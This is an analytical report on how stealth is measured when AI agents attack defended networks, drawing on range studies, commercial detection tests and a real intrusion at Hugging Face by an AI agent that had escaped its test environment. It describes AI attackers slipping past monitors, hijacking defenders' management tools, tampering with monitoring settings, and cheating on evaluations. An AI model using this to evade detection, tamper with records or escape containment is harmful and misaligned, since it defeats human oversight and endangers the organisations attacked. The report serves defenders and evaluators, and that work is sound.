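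Penalties aren't directly comparable even between years of StealthCup. AIT's *StealthCup 2026* announces a second event in Québec on 31 October 2026 and tells returning players that the environment has changed, so their earlier runs won't carry over "one to one". If a team's penalty falls from one year to the next, the team may have become stealthier or the new range may raise fewer alerts. The organisers could check by running a recorded 2025 attack through the 2026 rules.

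## Range experiments with AI attackers

An AI agent can repeat an attack many times, and the assessor decides whether the agent has any reason to avoid alerts. Two evaluations from 2026 include a stealth score, one led by the Spanish security firm Alias Robotics and one by the testing company Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran two others in which alerts had no effect on the result. In the later AISI test, two models succeeded in every completed run on a network with active security software, which readers could easily mistake for evidence of stealth.

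### Twenty attacks against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on two ranges. One imitated a technology company's network of about 20 machines. The other, a military exercise, had about 15 machines split between a healthcare provider and a government agency.

Every attacker ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and imitated one of five state-backed hacking groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics. The researchers ran each combination of group, range and defender once, for 20 runs in total. They mainly wanted to know whether AI agents could imitate these groups well enough to mislead investigators, but they also measured stealth.

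The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and used the time to change passwords and tighten settings. It then watched Wazuh alerts, login records and network traffic, and could block addresses or lock accounts if it noticed an attack. Each run lasted about six hours.

Balassone and colleagues measure stealth as the time between the attacker's first observable action and the defender's first detection event, which can be an alert, a log entry or a response. A log entry may appear long before a rule matches or the defender responds. The caption to their results mentions only alerts and responses, so it isn't clear whether log entries counted in practice.

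| Group imitated | Enterprise range, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise range, alias2-mini defending | Military range, Opus 4.6 defending | Military range, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min | 8 min | 90 min | No result |
| APT29 | 121 min | 35 min | 35 min | 16 min |
| APT41 | 21 min | Never | 23 min | Never |
| APT44 | 49 min | 120 min | 10 min | No result |
| Lazarus | Never | Never | 14 min | No result |

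The times are approximate. The defenders never detected four of the attackers (the paper's text gives three, but its table lists four). Three more runs have no detection time. In one, the range's console crashed. In the other two, the defender's session ended early or the attack reached a stalemate. The attackers in these three runs had still scanned the network and tried to get in, so there was activity to detect. If the defender missed all three, seven of the 20 attackers went undetected.

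The attacker model was always the same, but the results changed with the defender. Opus 4.6 detected nine of its ten attackers, while alias2-mini detected four of the seven with a result. When the attacker imitated APT41, Opus detected it within 23 minutes on both ranges, and alias2-mini never detected it on either. Someone who saw only the alias2-mini runs would probably conclude that the APT41 agent was very stealthy.

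The smaller model sometimes did better than Opus, detecting the APT28 and APT29 attackers sooner on the enterprise range. Each combination was run only once, so some of these differences may well be due to chance.

The same caution applies to the groups that the agents imitated. Balassone and colleagues describe APT28 as aggressive and APT29 as ultra-stealthy. The APT29 agent lasted about two hours, longer than any other attacker that a defender eventually noticed. But on the military range, against the same defender model, it lasted 35 minutes, while the APT28 agent lasted 90.

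Opus took a median of 23 minutes to notice attackers on the military range and 49 minutes on the enterprise range, counting the undetected attacker as the slowest detection. In those military runs, network barriers kept the attackers at the edge, and they took over no machines. They spent much of their time scanning and guessing passwords. Failed attempts can raise many alerts, as they did for the scripted tools in the Swedish experiment, so an agent may look less stealthy because the network blocks quieter actions.

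### Attackers that went unnoticed without hiding

Balassone and colleagues slightly overstate when they report that none of the attackers used traditional evasion, such as disguising traffic or removing traces. Their own list of observed techniques includes disguised commands and tampering with monitoring tools. Still, they leave stealth-focused instructions to future work, so the agents had little explicit reason to avoid detection beyond the habits of the groups they imitated, but some went unnoticed anyway.

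In one of those runs, an attacker on the military range made more than 80,000 password guesses, and the defender, alias2-mini, never detected it. In other runs, password guessing was one of the main things that exposed attackers, because it triggered Wazuh alerts at level 10, well above the default threshold of 3. It therefore seems likely that Wazuh also raised alerts in this run and the defender didn't act on them. If so, the result is about the defender's attention. It would be about the rules only if Wazuh had raised no alerts, and the paper gives no alert count to check this.

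Early detection didn't reliably help. The fastest detection took eight minutes, but the attacker in that run still went on to take over all 12 machines that Balassone and colleagues counted as targets. On the military range, the barriers between parts of the network stopped both detected and undetected attackers. The researchers found that changing the default passwords on security tools mattered more than real-time detection.

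Detection can also come too late to be useful. The Lazarus attacker took control of the enterprise network's Windows domain in 84 minutes while Opus was defending. Splunk's default schedule, described earlier, can delay an alert by up to 70 minutes, so a team using it might not learn of an attack this fast until it is over.

In eight of the ten enterprise runs, attackers took over Velociraptor, the tool the defenders used to manage and investigate their machines, and sent commands through it. Balassone and colleagues call this an emergent form of stealth because network-level detection couldn't pick up commands sent through this trusted channel. But the defenders noticed seven of the ten enterprise attackers at some point, including at least five of the eight that took over Velociraptor. Scanning or password guessing may have exposed these attackers before they reached the tool.

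The study also doesn't show that detection rules would miss this kind of activity. A rule on each computer could still check which programs the management tool starts, and another could alert when someone logs in to the tool from an unexpected machine. The result depends on whether such rules were on and whether an exception covered everything the tool did.

### Detection settings that changed during the attack

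For the enterprise range, Balassone and colleagues list Wazuh Manager 4.3.10, Velociraptor 0.6.7, Arkime (which stores network traffic) and Elasticsearch (a search database). They report Wazuh agents on all eight "managed endpoints", but the network had about 20 machines, so some attacker actions on the others may have left no record in Wazuh. For the military range, they list Wazuh, Velociraptor and Elasticsearch without versions and say that every endpoint had a Wazuh agent.

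The main text of the paper doesn't state which rules were on, what the alert threshold was or whether there were exceptions. Another assessor could use the version numbers to install the same release with its default rules, but this would match the original setup only if the researchers hadn't changed those defaults. Holm and Helgeson, who also used Wazuh, did report their alert threshold and the source of their added rules.

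Even a complete list of settings from the start of each run would have gone out of date. In the table of detection triggers, two of the enterprise detections came from scripts, which the defender agents probably wrote themselves. In at least two enterprise runs, the attackers also tampered with the configuration of the monitoring tools. Detection content could therefore differ between runs, or change during a run, even though every run started with the same products.

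Low alert counts are also harder to trust because an agent in a stealth test could cheat by tampering with the record of the alerts it triggers. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the agent can reach the machine that keeps the record, an assessor needs a second copy elsewhere to rule out tampering.

The paper's one large alert figure comes from the enterprise run with the APT41 persona and Opus defending, in which the attacker searched more than 48,000 Wazuh alerts for user names. Balassone and colleagues mention the search to show how an attacker can exploit a monitoring system, and they don't say what caused the alerts.

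The 48,000 alerts could have come from several sources besides the attacker. The range's builders had planted traces of earlier intrusions, including malware, before either agent arrived. The defender also changed many settings, and in that same run its overly aggressive hardening caused five incidents. The main text describes no simulated users and no period in which the researchers recorded ordinary activity. Without that baseline, anyone scoring the attacker by those alerts could easily blame it for the defender's activity. Time to detection doesn't depend on alert counts but has a related weakness, since a defender could react to a planted trace and appear to have found the new intruder. A language model drew up the timelines from the logs and a human checked them, which should reduce such mistakes but may not remove them.

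### Irregular's evasion score

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and compared it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports each model's stealth as a single percentage, its average success rate on evasion challenges. These belong to one of three test suites, which has 22 short, well-defined challenges in network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

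Irregular's summary doesn't define success in Evasion or name the product, rule set or threshold used. "Evasion" could cover anything from getting a program past a virus scanner to moving through a monitored network without raising alerts, and a model might be good at one and poor at the other.

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, and its average success in the other two categories was 100%. Both challenges it never solved must therefore be in Evasion. If every challenge counts equally towards the average, Evasion must contain at least five challenges, because with four challenges and two of them unsolved, the average couldn't exceed 50%.

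If there were exactly five evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in about 87% of its attempts at the three it could solve. If there were ten, it would have succeeded in about 65% of its attempts at the eight it could solve. The first pattern suggests that the model usually evades detection except in a few situations, and the second suggests that it is unreliable in most situations. Readers need the results for each challenge to tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

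GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the rest of Irregular's tests. On FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average success rate on longer, multi-stage attacks was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flat evasion score might mean that a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at staying unnoticed.

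But the detection content could produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of the evasion challenges have rules that catch every approach either model can think of, and the other half have rules that miss even a clumsy attempt. Both models would score about 50%, and so would a moderately better attacker. Testing at several operating points might reveal a difference that doesn't show up at just one. Irregular's summary also gives no margin of error or number of attempts, so the one-point gap is no evidence that GPT-6 Astra is stealthier.

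### A range where alerts carried no penalty

AISI had recognised the problem of missing defences well before its 2026 tests. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as a limitation of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem also described a move towards custom ranges with realistic networks and defensive tools.

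AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The range was more realistic than a capture-the-flag challenge but still undefended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

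AISI says its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. It concludes that it can't say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The test therefore produced no result on stealth, since without defensive tools on the network, the lack of alerts isn't evidence that the model was stealthy.

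If AISI had recorded enough telemetry, researchers could replay it through a rule set and count the alerts. But the count would describe an agent that had no reason to avoid alerts. StealthCup's human teams improved their stealth scores sharply within a day once they had a penalty and a dashboard. An AI agent given both might also improve, or it might do worse if avoiding alerts took many extra steps and some of those steps raised alerts. Replaying the April runs couldn't show which would happen.

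A replay would also need to account for how far each model got in the attack. Mythos Preview completed six more steps than Opus 4.6 on average, and each extra step could trigger another detection rule, so the more capable model could easily look noisier if total alerts were compared. Comparing alerts only over the steps both models completed would be fairer, though they might still carry out the same step in different ways.

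### Zero Energy

In the April post, AISI said that future work would use hardened and defended ranges, including some with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Its Zero Energy range, reported in December 2026, partly fulfilled this plan. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range was meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path in a security-reviewed enterprise network where nobody has intentionally planted one.

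The fullest press account is Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows systems for corporate work, management, and research and development. The agent started on a machine with network access to these systems but no login for them. To succeed, it had to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

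GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median of 42.6 hours. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut another run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with cyberattacks.

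The range ran automated endpoint protection but had no security team and no human or AI incident response. AISI's abstract and the press accounts don't name the endpoint product, describe its policy or give an alert count. The press accounts do report other security settings. For example, AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

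What the 23 successes show about the endpoint product depends on its policy. If the product was set to block attacks, it failed to stop the agents all 23 times. In detection-only mode it couldn't have stopped them, so their success would not be evidence that it is weak. The word "automated" suggests that it could block attacks, but a product can also raise alerts automatically.

With nobody responding to alerts, an agent could have succeeded whether it raised none or several hundred. AISI reports that the models devised experiments, tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. This trial and error might be noisy, but it raises an alert only if a rule matches it, and rule authors may not have anticipated some of the experiments.

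Long runs also give rules more chances to fire and defenders more time to react. A team that saw an alert in the first hour would have most of the median GPT-6.2 Astra run left to respond. The fastest run would leave less time, since it took five hours and 18 minutes, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

A misconfigured router in the range would probably have affected any alert count too. It let the agents reach internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing ones, so they could skip part of the intended attack and any alerts those steps would have raised. Mathur reports that AISI plans to correct this and test agents from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

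The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. (AISI's July 2026 exercise on its own research platform, by contrast, tested a system in actual use.) If AISI later published an alert count, readers would need to know whether a working organisation, whose users would set off false alarms, could tolerate the same detection settings.

### What AISI and the NCSC conclude about evasion

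Neither body claims that the models evaded defenders. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, notes that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace any detection" or any security team that was actively responding. Outpacing detection is different from avoiding it, since an agent that raises an alert in its first minute could still win if it finishes before anybody reacts. Counting alerts would rate that agent as noisy, but comparing the time of the first alert with the time of success would show that the alerts hadn't mattered.

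The NCSC responded on the day the results came out with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying the results don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". He also said they don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

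Diario TI reports the stronger claim that Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, although detection helps only if defenders react in time. This is an expert's judgement and may be right, but the press accounts give no alert data from Zero Energy to support it. A range without a security team also can't show that such a team would detect the models.

Haigh is more worried about ordinary organisations. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. This fits his caution about capable teams, because an organisation where nobody reads the alerts is in much the same position as Zero Energy.

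### What the four tests disclosed

Irregular and AISI compared AI models with one another, and Balassone and colleagues used a single attacker model throughout. None of these tests included a human team or a scripted tool under the same monitoring, so the results can't show whether AI agents are quieter than human attackers, even on these networks.

In the table, "not stated" applies only to the main text of *Synthetic APTs* and to Irregular's summary. The Zero Energy column is based on AISI's abstract and press accounts. AISI's longer technical report may specify more.

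| Item | Balassone and colleagues | Irregular, Evasion | AISI, The Last Ones | AISI, Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth measure | Time to the defender's first detection event | Average success rate, with success undefined | None | None in the abstract or press accounts |
| Product | Wazuh, Velociraptor and Elasticsearch, plus Arkime on the enterprise range | Not stated | No defensive tools | Endpoint protection, unnamed |
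| Version | Wazuh 4.3.10 and Velociraptor 0.6.7 on the enterprise range; not stated for the military range | Not stated | Not applicable | Not given |
| Rules on | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable | Not given |
| Alert threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable | Not given |
| Exceptions | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable | Not given |
| Blocking or detection-only | Defender agents could block | Not stated | Not applicable | Not given |
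| Benign baseline | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable | No real users; simulated activity not mentioned |
| Comparison attacker | None; one model imitating five groups | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

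## Tests against commercial products and live organisations

On a range that uses open-source tools, the assessor can read every rule that might have caught the agent. Most vendors of commercial EDR products keep their rules secret, and organisations seldom publish their own exceptions and thresholds. Tests against these products and organisations are closer to what an intruder would face, but assessors find it much harder to explain why an alert did or didn't appear.

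### An automated attacker against Microsoft Defender XDR

In May 2026, Prinos and Brush ran NodeZero, an automated attacker made by their employer Horizon3.ai, against Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that includes Microsoft's EDR. They didn't calculate a stealth score for NodeZero, because they were working out how to test AI agents that defend a network by choosing its security settings. But they recorded the two things any stealth score requires, the attacker's actions and the product's reactions.

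The lab had seven Windows machines, one Linux machine and no human users. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation, connected the machines. One NodeZero attack took between one and two hours.

Each experiment had four stages:

1. **Preflight** checked that the machines were reachable, that Defender was working on them and that the login details were still valid.
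2. **Setup** gave every machine the same starting configuration and ran NodeZero once as a baseline.
3. **The loop** let an AI defence agent choose settings from a catalogue, deployed them, ran NodeZero again and gave the agent the results for its next choice.
4. **Teardown** removed the settings and cleared the alerts that the attacks had left in Microsoft's cloud.

One defence agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco. The researchers ran 20 attacks across four pairs of trials. Four were baseline attacks, one per pair, and the other 16 came after the agents had changed settings.

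Early trials showed why teardown matters. Leftover alerts led Defender to rate the machines as high-risk. It then locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions before they could produce telemetry. Several attacks in a row returned almost no results. An assessor who looked only at the number of alerts could have mistaken those failed attacks for stealthy ones. If two agents attack the same network in turn, alerts from the first may also make the product stricter towards the second.

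### Telemetry built for analysts

The paper's first lesson is that Defender's telemetry is better suited to investigating incidents than to measuring detection. Two of the settings the defence agents chose most often were attack surface reduction rules, which block or log particular kinds of behaviour. In the event table that Prinos and Brush used, Microsoft reports at most one event an hour for each process that triggers such a rule, with the time of the first occurrence.

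If an agent triggers a rule 60 times in an hour from one process, an analyst would probably prefer to see one line in the table instead of 60. But a stealth score based on that table could count the other 59 actions as unnoticed.

The times are also unreliable. Neither rule logged a block within 60 seconds of a matching NodeZero action, and the median gaps were between 8 and 24 minutes. In an attack that lasts one or two hours, an error of that size could hide most differences in time to first alert.

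Dividing alerts by attempts also gives misleading detection rates. The rule for detecting password theft from Windows memory fired 55 times, and NodeZero attempted such theft 370 times, which suggests a detection rate of 15%. But 38 of the 55 events came from `svchost.exe`, a standard Windows process, and the rest came from Azure's own agents and other system processes. Prinos and Brush conclude that the rule fired mostly on harmless activity. The true rate could be close to zero, or the hourly limit could have hidden genuine matches.

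These false alarms also show that a range without users still has some harmless activity. Windows and the cloud platform produced enough of it to set off a rule dozens of times.

The way the researchers matched attacks to alerts may have inflated another figure in the paper, Defender's detection rate. In the first and last attacks of each trial, Defender was recorded as detecting between 86% and 100% of events and preventing at most 15%. The researchers matched attacker actions to Defender's records by machine and approximate time, and collected about 207,000 of what they call defensive alerts. If these were spread evenly over the 20 attacks and eight machines, each machine would have produced one every three to six seconds. Almost any action would then have a Defender record close to it in time, whether or not the action had caused it.

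NodeZero's log contains 15 actions in which the attack code reached its target but something prevented it from running. Defender's telemetry shows a block on the same machine within five minutes for 13 of them but none for the other two, although NodeZero's log lists the EDR as the cause of both failures. An assessor who relied only on Defender's records would have called those two actions undetected, but 15 cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

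### Attributing blocks to a policy

Defender also includes Automated Investigation and Response (AIR), which can restrict accounts without human approval. Customers can choose how much it does automatically and exempt particular accounts, but they can't see how it reaches each decision. Prinos and Brush left AIR at its default setting, full automation, and counted its blocks separately from those of the rules the defence agents had chosen.

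| Pair | Model behind the defence agent | Attacks after the baseline | Blocks by chosen rules | Blocks by AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 14 | 794 |
| 1 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 2 | 12 | 607 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 762 |
| 2 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 3 | 1,563 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
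| 4 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 1 | 0 | 926 |

The rules the customer had switched on account for 51 of the 4,758 blocks, or about 1%. Elsewhere the paper reports 102 firings of the same rules. Some may have come from rules set to log without blocking, but even counting all 102 as blocks would raise the share to only about 2%. An assessor who documented only these rules would therefore miss the source of nearly all the blocks.

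The totals probably exaggerate how many decisions AIR made, because a single restriction could produce hundreds of blocks. AIR restricted essentially one account, the one NodeZero used for its first foothold, and then blocked that account's attempts to open files and connect to other machines. The other accounts NodeZero used, including administrator accounts, stayed unrestricted. Another agent might have received a much better stealth score just by starting from a different account.

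Turning AIR off would make the chosen rules easier to measure and, for a stealth score, would keep AIR from cutting attacks short. But Prinos and Brush point out that the results might not reflect what companies run, since full automation is the default. They recommend reporting the two sources of blocks side by side and using separate experiments to isolate each component.

### Changes in the product during the test

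Third, Defender's behaviour varied over the nine days of testing, although nobody had changed its configuration. AIR made 111 blocks during a baseline attack on 18 May and 991 during another on 20 May. New types of automatic block also appeared in the telemetry. These changes occurred even though the researchers had disabled Defender's cloud-delivered protection to avoid Microsoft's independent updates to it.

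Leftover alerts explain some of the variation. After the second pair, the researchers began fully clearing AIR's accumulated state between runs, and the remaining two baselines had only 2 and 71 automatic blocks. But in the fourth pair, the only choice made by the agent running on Foundation-Sec-8B was to disable a protection that was already off. The settings did not change, yet AIR's blocks rose from 71 to 924.

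NodeZero may have caused part of that increase, because it doesn't follow exactly the same path each time. The experiment can't separate NodeZero's variation from Defender's. An assessor who tested one agent on Monday and another on Wednesday, with one run each, would have the same problem. Alternating the agents over several days would help, as would repeating a fixed scripted attack between runs. If the scripted attack suddenly raised many more alerts, the assessor would have good reason to suspect that the product's behaviour had changed.

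Prinos and Brush tested only one product against one attacker in one small lab, so other products may vary less. Their results still suggest that a single run against a commercial EDR product is very weak evidence about stealth.

### Two monitoring systems on AISI's cloud platform

AISI compared two monitoring systems in an exercise on its own infrastructure. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several AI models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform. The copy was separate from production and held no real data, but its detection systems and defences matched production exactly.

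The exercise assumed an attacker with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine. Staff tried three methods: a model reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each of its actions. The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found a way to reach other users' data by combining five steps. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees.

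A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on individual machines, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour. It detected repeated attempts to assume credentials, in which a program requests to act under another identity, and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

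The basic system raised no alerts about the agent, but the advanced system, a commercial product, flagged at least some of its behaviour. Someone with only the basic system's results would not have known that the agent had done anything conspicuous. Both systems monitored the same exercise, so the attacker's skill can't explain the difference.

The difference could still come from telemetry, rules or thresholds. The advanced system had sensors on the machines. The basic one may have lacked them, so the credential requests may never have reached it.

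AISI doesn't name either product or describe its rules, so readers can't choose between these explanations. AISI could narrow down the explanations by checking whether the basic system received the requests and, if it did, replaying those requests with every rule on and no alert threshold.

AISI also doesn't say how many actions the agent took or what share of them the advanced system flagged. The alerts might have covered the successful five-step attack or only failed attempts along the way, a difference that would matter a lot to a defender.

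The staging environment probably made some activity easier to notice, because unexpected traffic stands out on a system with few users. The same traffic might look ordinary in production, where researchers run experiments all day.

### Human testers and AI agents on a university network

The range tests of AI agents included no human attackers, but Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested agents and human professionals on the same live network. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) identifies the network, which had about 8,000 machines, as that of Stanford's computer science department.

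Ten professional testers each spent up to ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. The researchers gave the same task to several existing AI agents and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, which can run several agents in parallel. The better version found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten humans. The score rewarded technically difficult and serious findings and gave no credit for avoiding alerts.

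The university's IT staff knew about the test. When the security systems flagged an action that staff would normally have stopped, they manually approved it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the study therefore did not test authentic defensive conditions.

ARTEMIS's second place is therefore evidence of skill at finding vulnerabilities, but not of an ability to stay unnoticed, and the same is true of the human testers' results. Some of the successful attacks may have included actions the university would ordinarily have blocked in the first hour.

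The approvals could have shown which person or agent triggered the university's defences most often, a comparison that other tests lack. However, the paper's main text doesn't list the flagged actions with their times and the person or agent responsible, or give a total. Lin and colleagues plan to connect their logging to defensive tools such as SIEM systems in future work.

Even with those counts, the comparison would need care because the university required intrusion detection, advanced EDR and central logging only on moderate- and high-risk systems. Most vulnerabilities were found by only one or two participants, so the participants may have spent their time on machines with quite different monitoring. A participant who worked mainly on low-risk machines could have seemed stealthy for that reason alone.

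ARTEMIS's parallel work might also have affected the count. It ran nearly three sub-agents at once on average, and up to eight. A rule that triggers on many events within a few minutes would be more likely to fire on this activity than on one person carrying out the same actions in sequence.

How staff recorded their approvals also matters. If approving an action created a lasting exception, a later participant could have done the same thing without being flagged, so the order of the tests could have affected the stealth results even though every participant attacked the same network. If staff approved each occurrence separately, everyone would have faced the same rules.

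### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A real intrusion provides evidence a test cannot, because the defenders don't know it is coming. In August 2026 SANS, a US organisation that trains security professionals, described a four-day attack by an AI agent on an unnamed company. SANS quoted the company's debrief for other security teams: "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level."

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A companion page from SANS dates the incident to July 2026 and directs readers to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, also names the company in another post for SANS. The attacker came from an OpenAI test in which models escaped their intended environment, and OpenAI (2026) says it is reviewing what its models did inside Hugging Face's network.

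A defender may not have spoken the quoted line. The August post attributes it to the team's debrief, but the companion page lists it among questions asked at the debrief and includes its continuation, "How does the SOC miss this?", which sounds more like an audience member.

The company's account supports the substance of the remark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company uses language models to sort through its security telemetry, and that a correlation between several signals revealed the attack. It also lists improvements made afterwards, including changes to alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

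Hugging Face followed this with a detailed technical timeline on 27 July. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the incident, the security system connected the signals but assigned them the wrong severity and didn't alert the on-call staff, which delayed the response. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) agrees about the severity but reports that nothing connected the signals while the attack was running. That claim is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's own statement, unless the signals were connected very late.

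This agent was stealthy if one counts the people paged at the time, but not if one counts alerts. The paging threshold works much like OSSEC's separate threshold for e-mail.

SANS blames detection rules tuned for human attackers. It argues that the agent worked slowly along many paths and never produced an event severe enough to page anyone. But the agent did not work slowly throughout the attack. By noze's count, it took 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 the next day, or about one every 11 seconds. Lee's narrower claim, that each probe in the early reconnaissance fell below the threshold for escalation, seems more plausible.

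The rules may also have ranked some events too low. During the weekend the agent took control of machines and stole credentials for internal systems. Another security team might well have ranked some of those actions as critical. A patient human intruder might also have stayed below the same thresholds, so the incident doesn't establish that the problem was specific to AI.

The total number of actions can't serve as the denominator for a detection rate. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's figure of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these from logs on an outside system that the agent had taken over, and matched them with its own records. Some happened before the agent entered Hugging Face's network, so the company's rules could not have detected them. Dividing the company's alerts by 17,600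 would make the agent look stealthier than it was.

SANS notes that the agent's probing blended into the company's legitimate automation, so a lower threshold for paging staff would probably have woken them for harmless scripts as well. The important alerts are easy to pick out once the intrusion is known. To judge whether the old threshold was a mistake, one would need to know how many harmless alerts had the same severity as those from the attack.

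Rules that raise the severity when several weak signals involve the same account or machine might reduce this problem. They would need testing against Hugging Face's ordinary traffic, since legitimate automation can also produce several weak signals. The company has a much better baseline of benign activity than any of the ranges, because its network has real users. It could replay the July telemetry together with several ordinary weeks and count how often each version of the rules would have paged someone.

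Decoys are fake credentials or systems. They could raise fewer false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. According to SANS, the defenders said they should have had some in place. SANS predicts that an agent issuing thousands of commands would trigger a decoy within the first hour, while a careful human would avoid it. StealthCup only partly supports this prediction, since its human teams seem to have learned to avoid the decoy files. An AI agent with similar feedback might do the same.

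## How to report detection content and make stealth results comparable

Most tests of AI agents, like the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, leave out information that readers need to interpret a stealth result. Assessors could close many of these gaps by publishing their settings and adding a comparison that another team can repeat, and some already do part of this. Any proposal below without a named source is this reference's own.

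### What product testers already report

In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE imitates known hacking groups on a test network and publishes what each commercial detection product reported at every step. Vendors can change their products' settings during the evaluation. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports that in the 2024 round they had a day to do so after the first detection test. The changes could include new detection rules or extra telemetry, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* says that vendors can then repeat steps to try for a better result, and that MITRE marks the resulting detections as configuration changes.

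Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, describe another mark, "delayed", for alerts that arrive significantly late. They combine the two marks in a quality score:

```
Q = visible steps with neither mark / all visible steps
```

A step is visible if the product at least recorded it. For a stealth result, it would be better to report late alerts and configuration changes separately. A late alert means the original rules caught the action, while a configuration change means somebody had to alter the product to detect it. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German magazine IT-Administrator, points out that the second kind of detection shows only that the vendor can set up its product to catch an attack it already knows.

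MITRE's mark shows that a vendor changed something, but Prinos and Brush note that the public results don't disclose the specific policy changes vendors make to improve their scores.

Headlines also tend to omit the marks. Sophos advertises 100% detection in the 2025 round and discloses in a footnote that the figure comes from the configuration-change run. Cybereason claims to have detected all 90 steps of the same round without any changes. Even if both vendors' claims are accurate, they describe different achievements.

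In 2024 MITRE also added harmless background activity and began publishing the number and severity of each product's alerts. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had 100% detection but a false-positive rate of 90%. ThreatDown, a vendor in that round, reports that its product raised 504 alerts, compared with an average of more than 60,520 across the 19 vendors. A median would be more informative, because one or two very noisy products could have raised most of the roughly 1.15 million alerts which that average implies.

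A low alert count can also come from merging alerts. In the 2025 round, some products raised a handful of alerts per scenario and others raised hundreds. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* explains that the products with fewer alerts weren't necessarily detecting less, because vendors increasingly combine related alerts into one case. That round also included a test of only harmless activity. Three products blocked some of it, including Cybereason's, although the company advertises zero false positives. Its claim may refer only to the detection tests.

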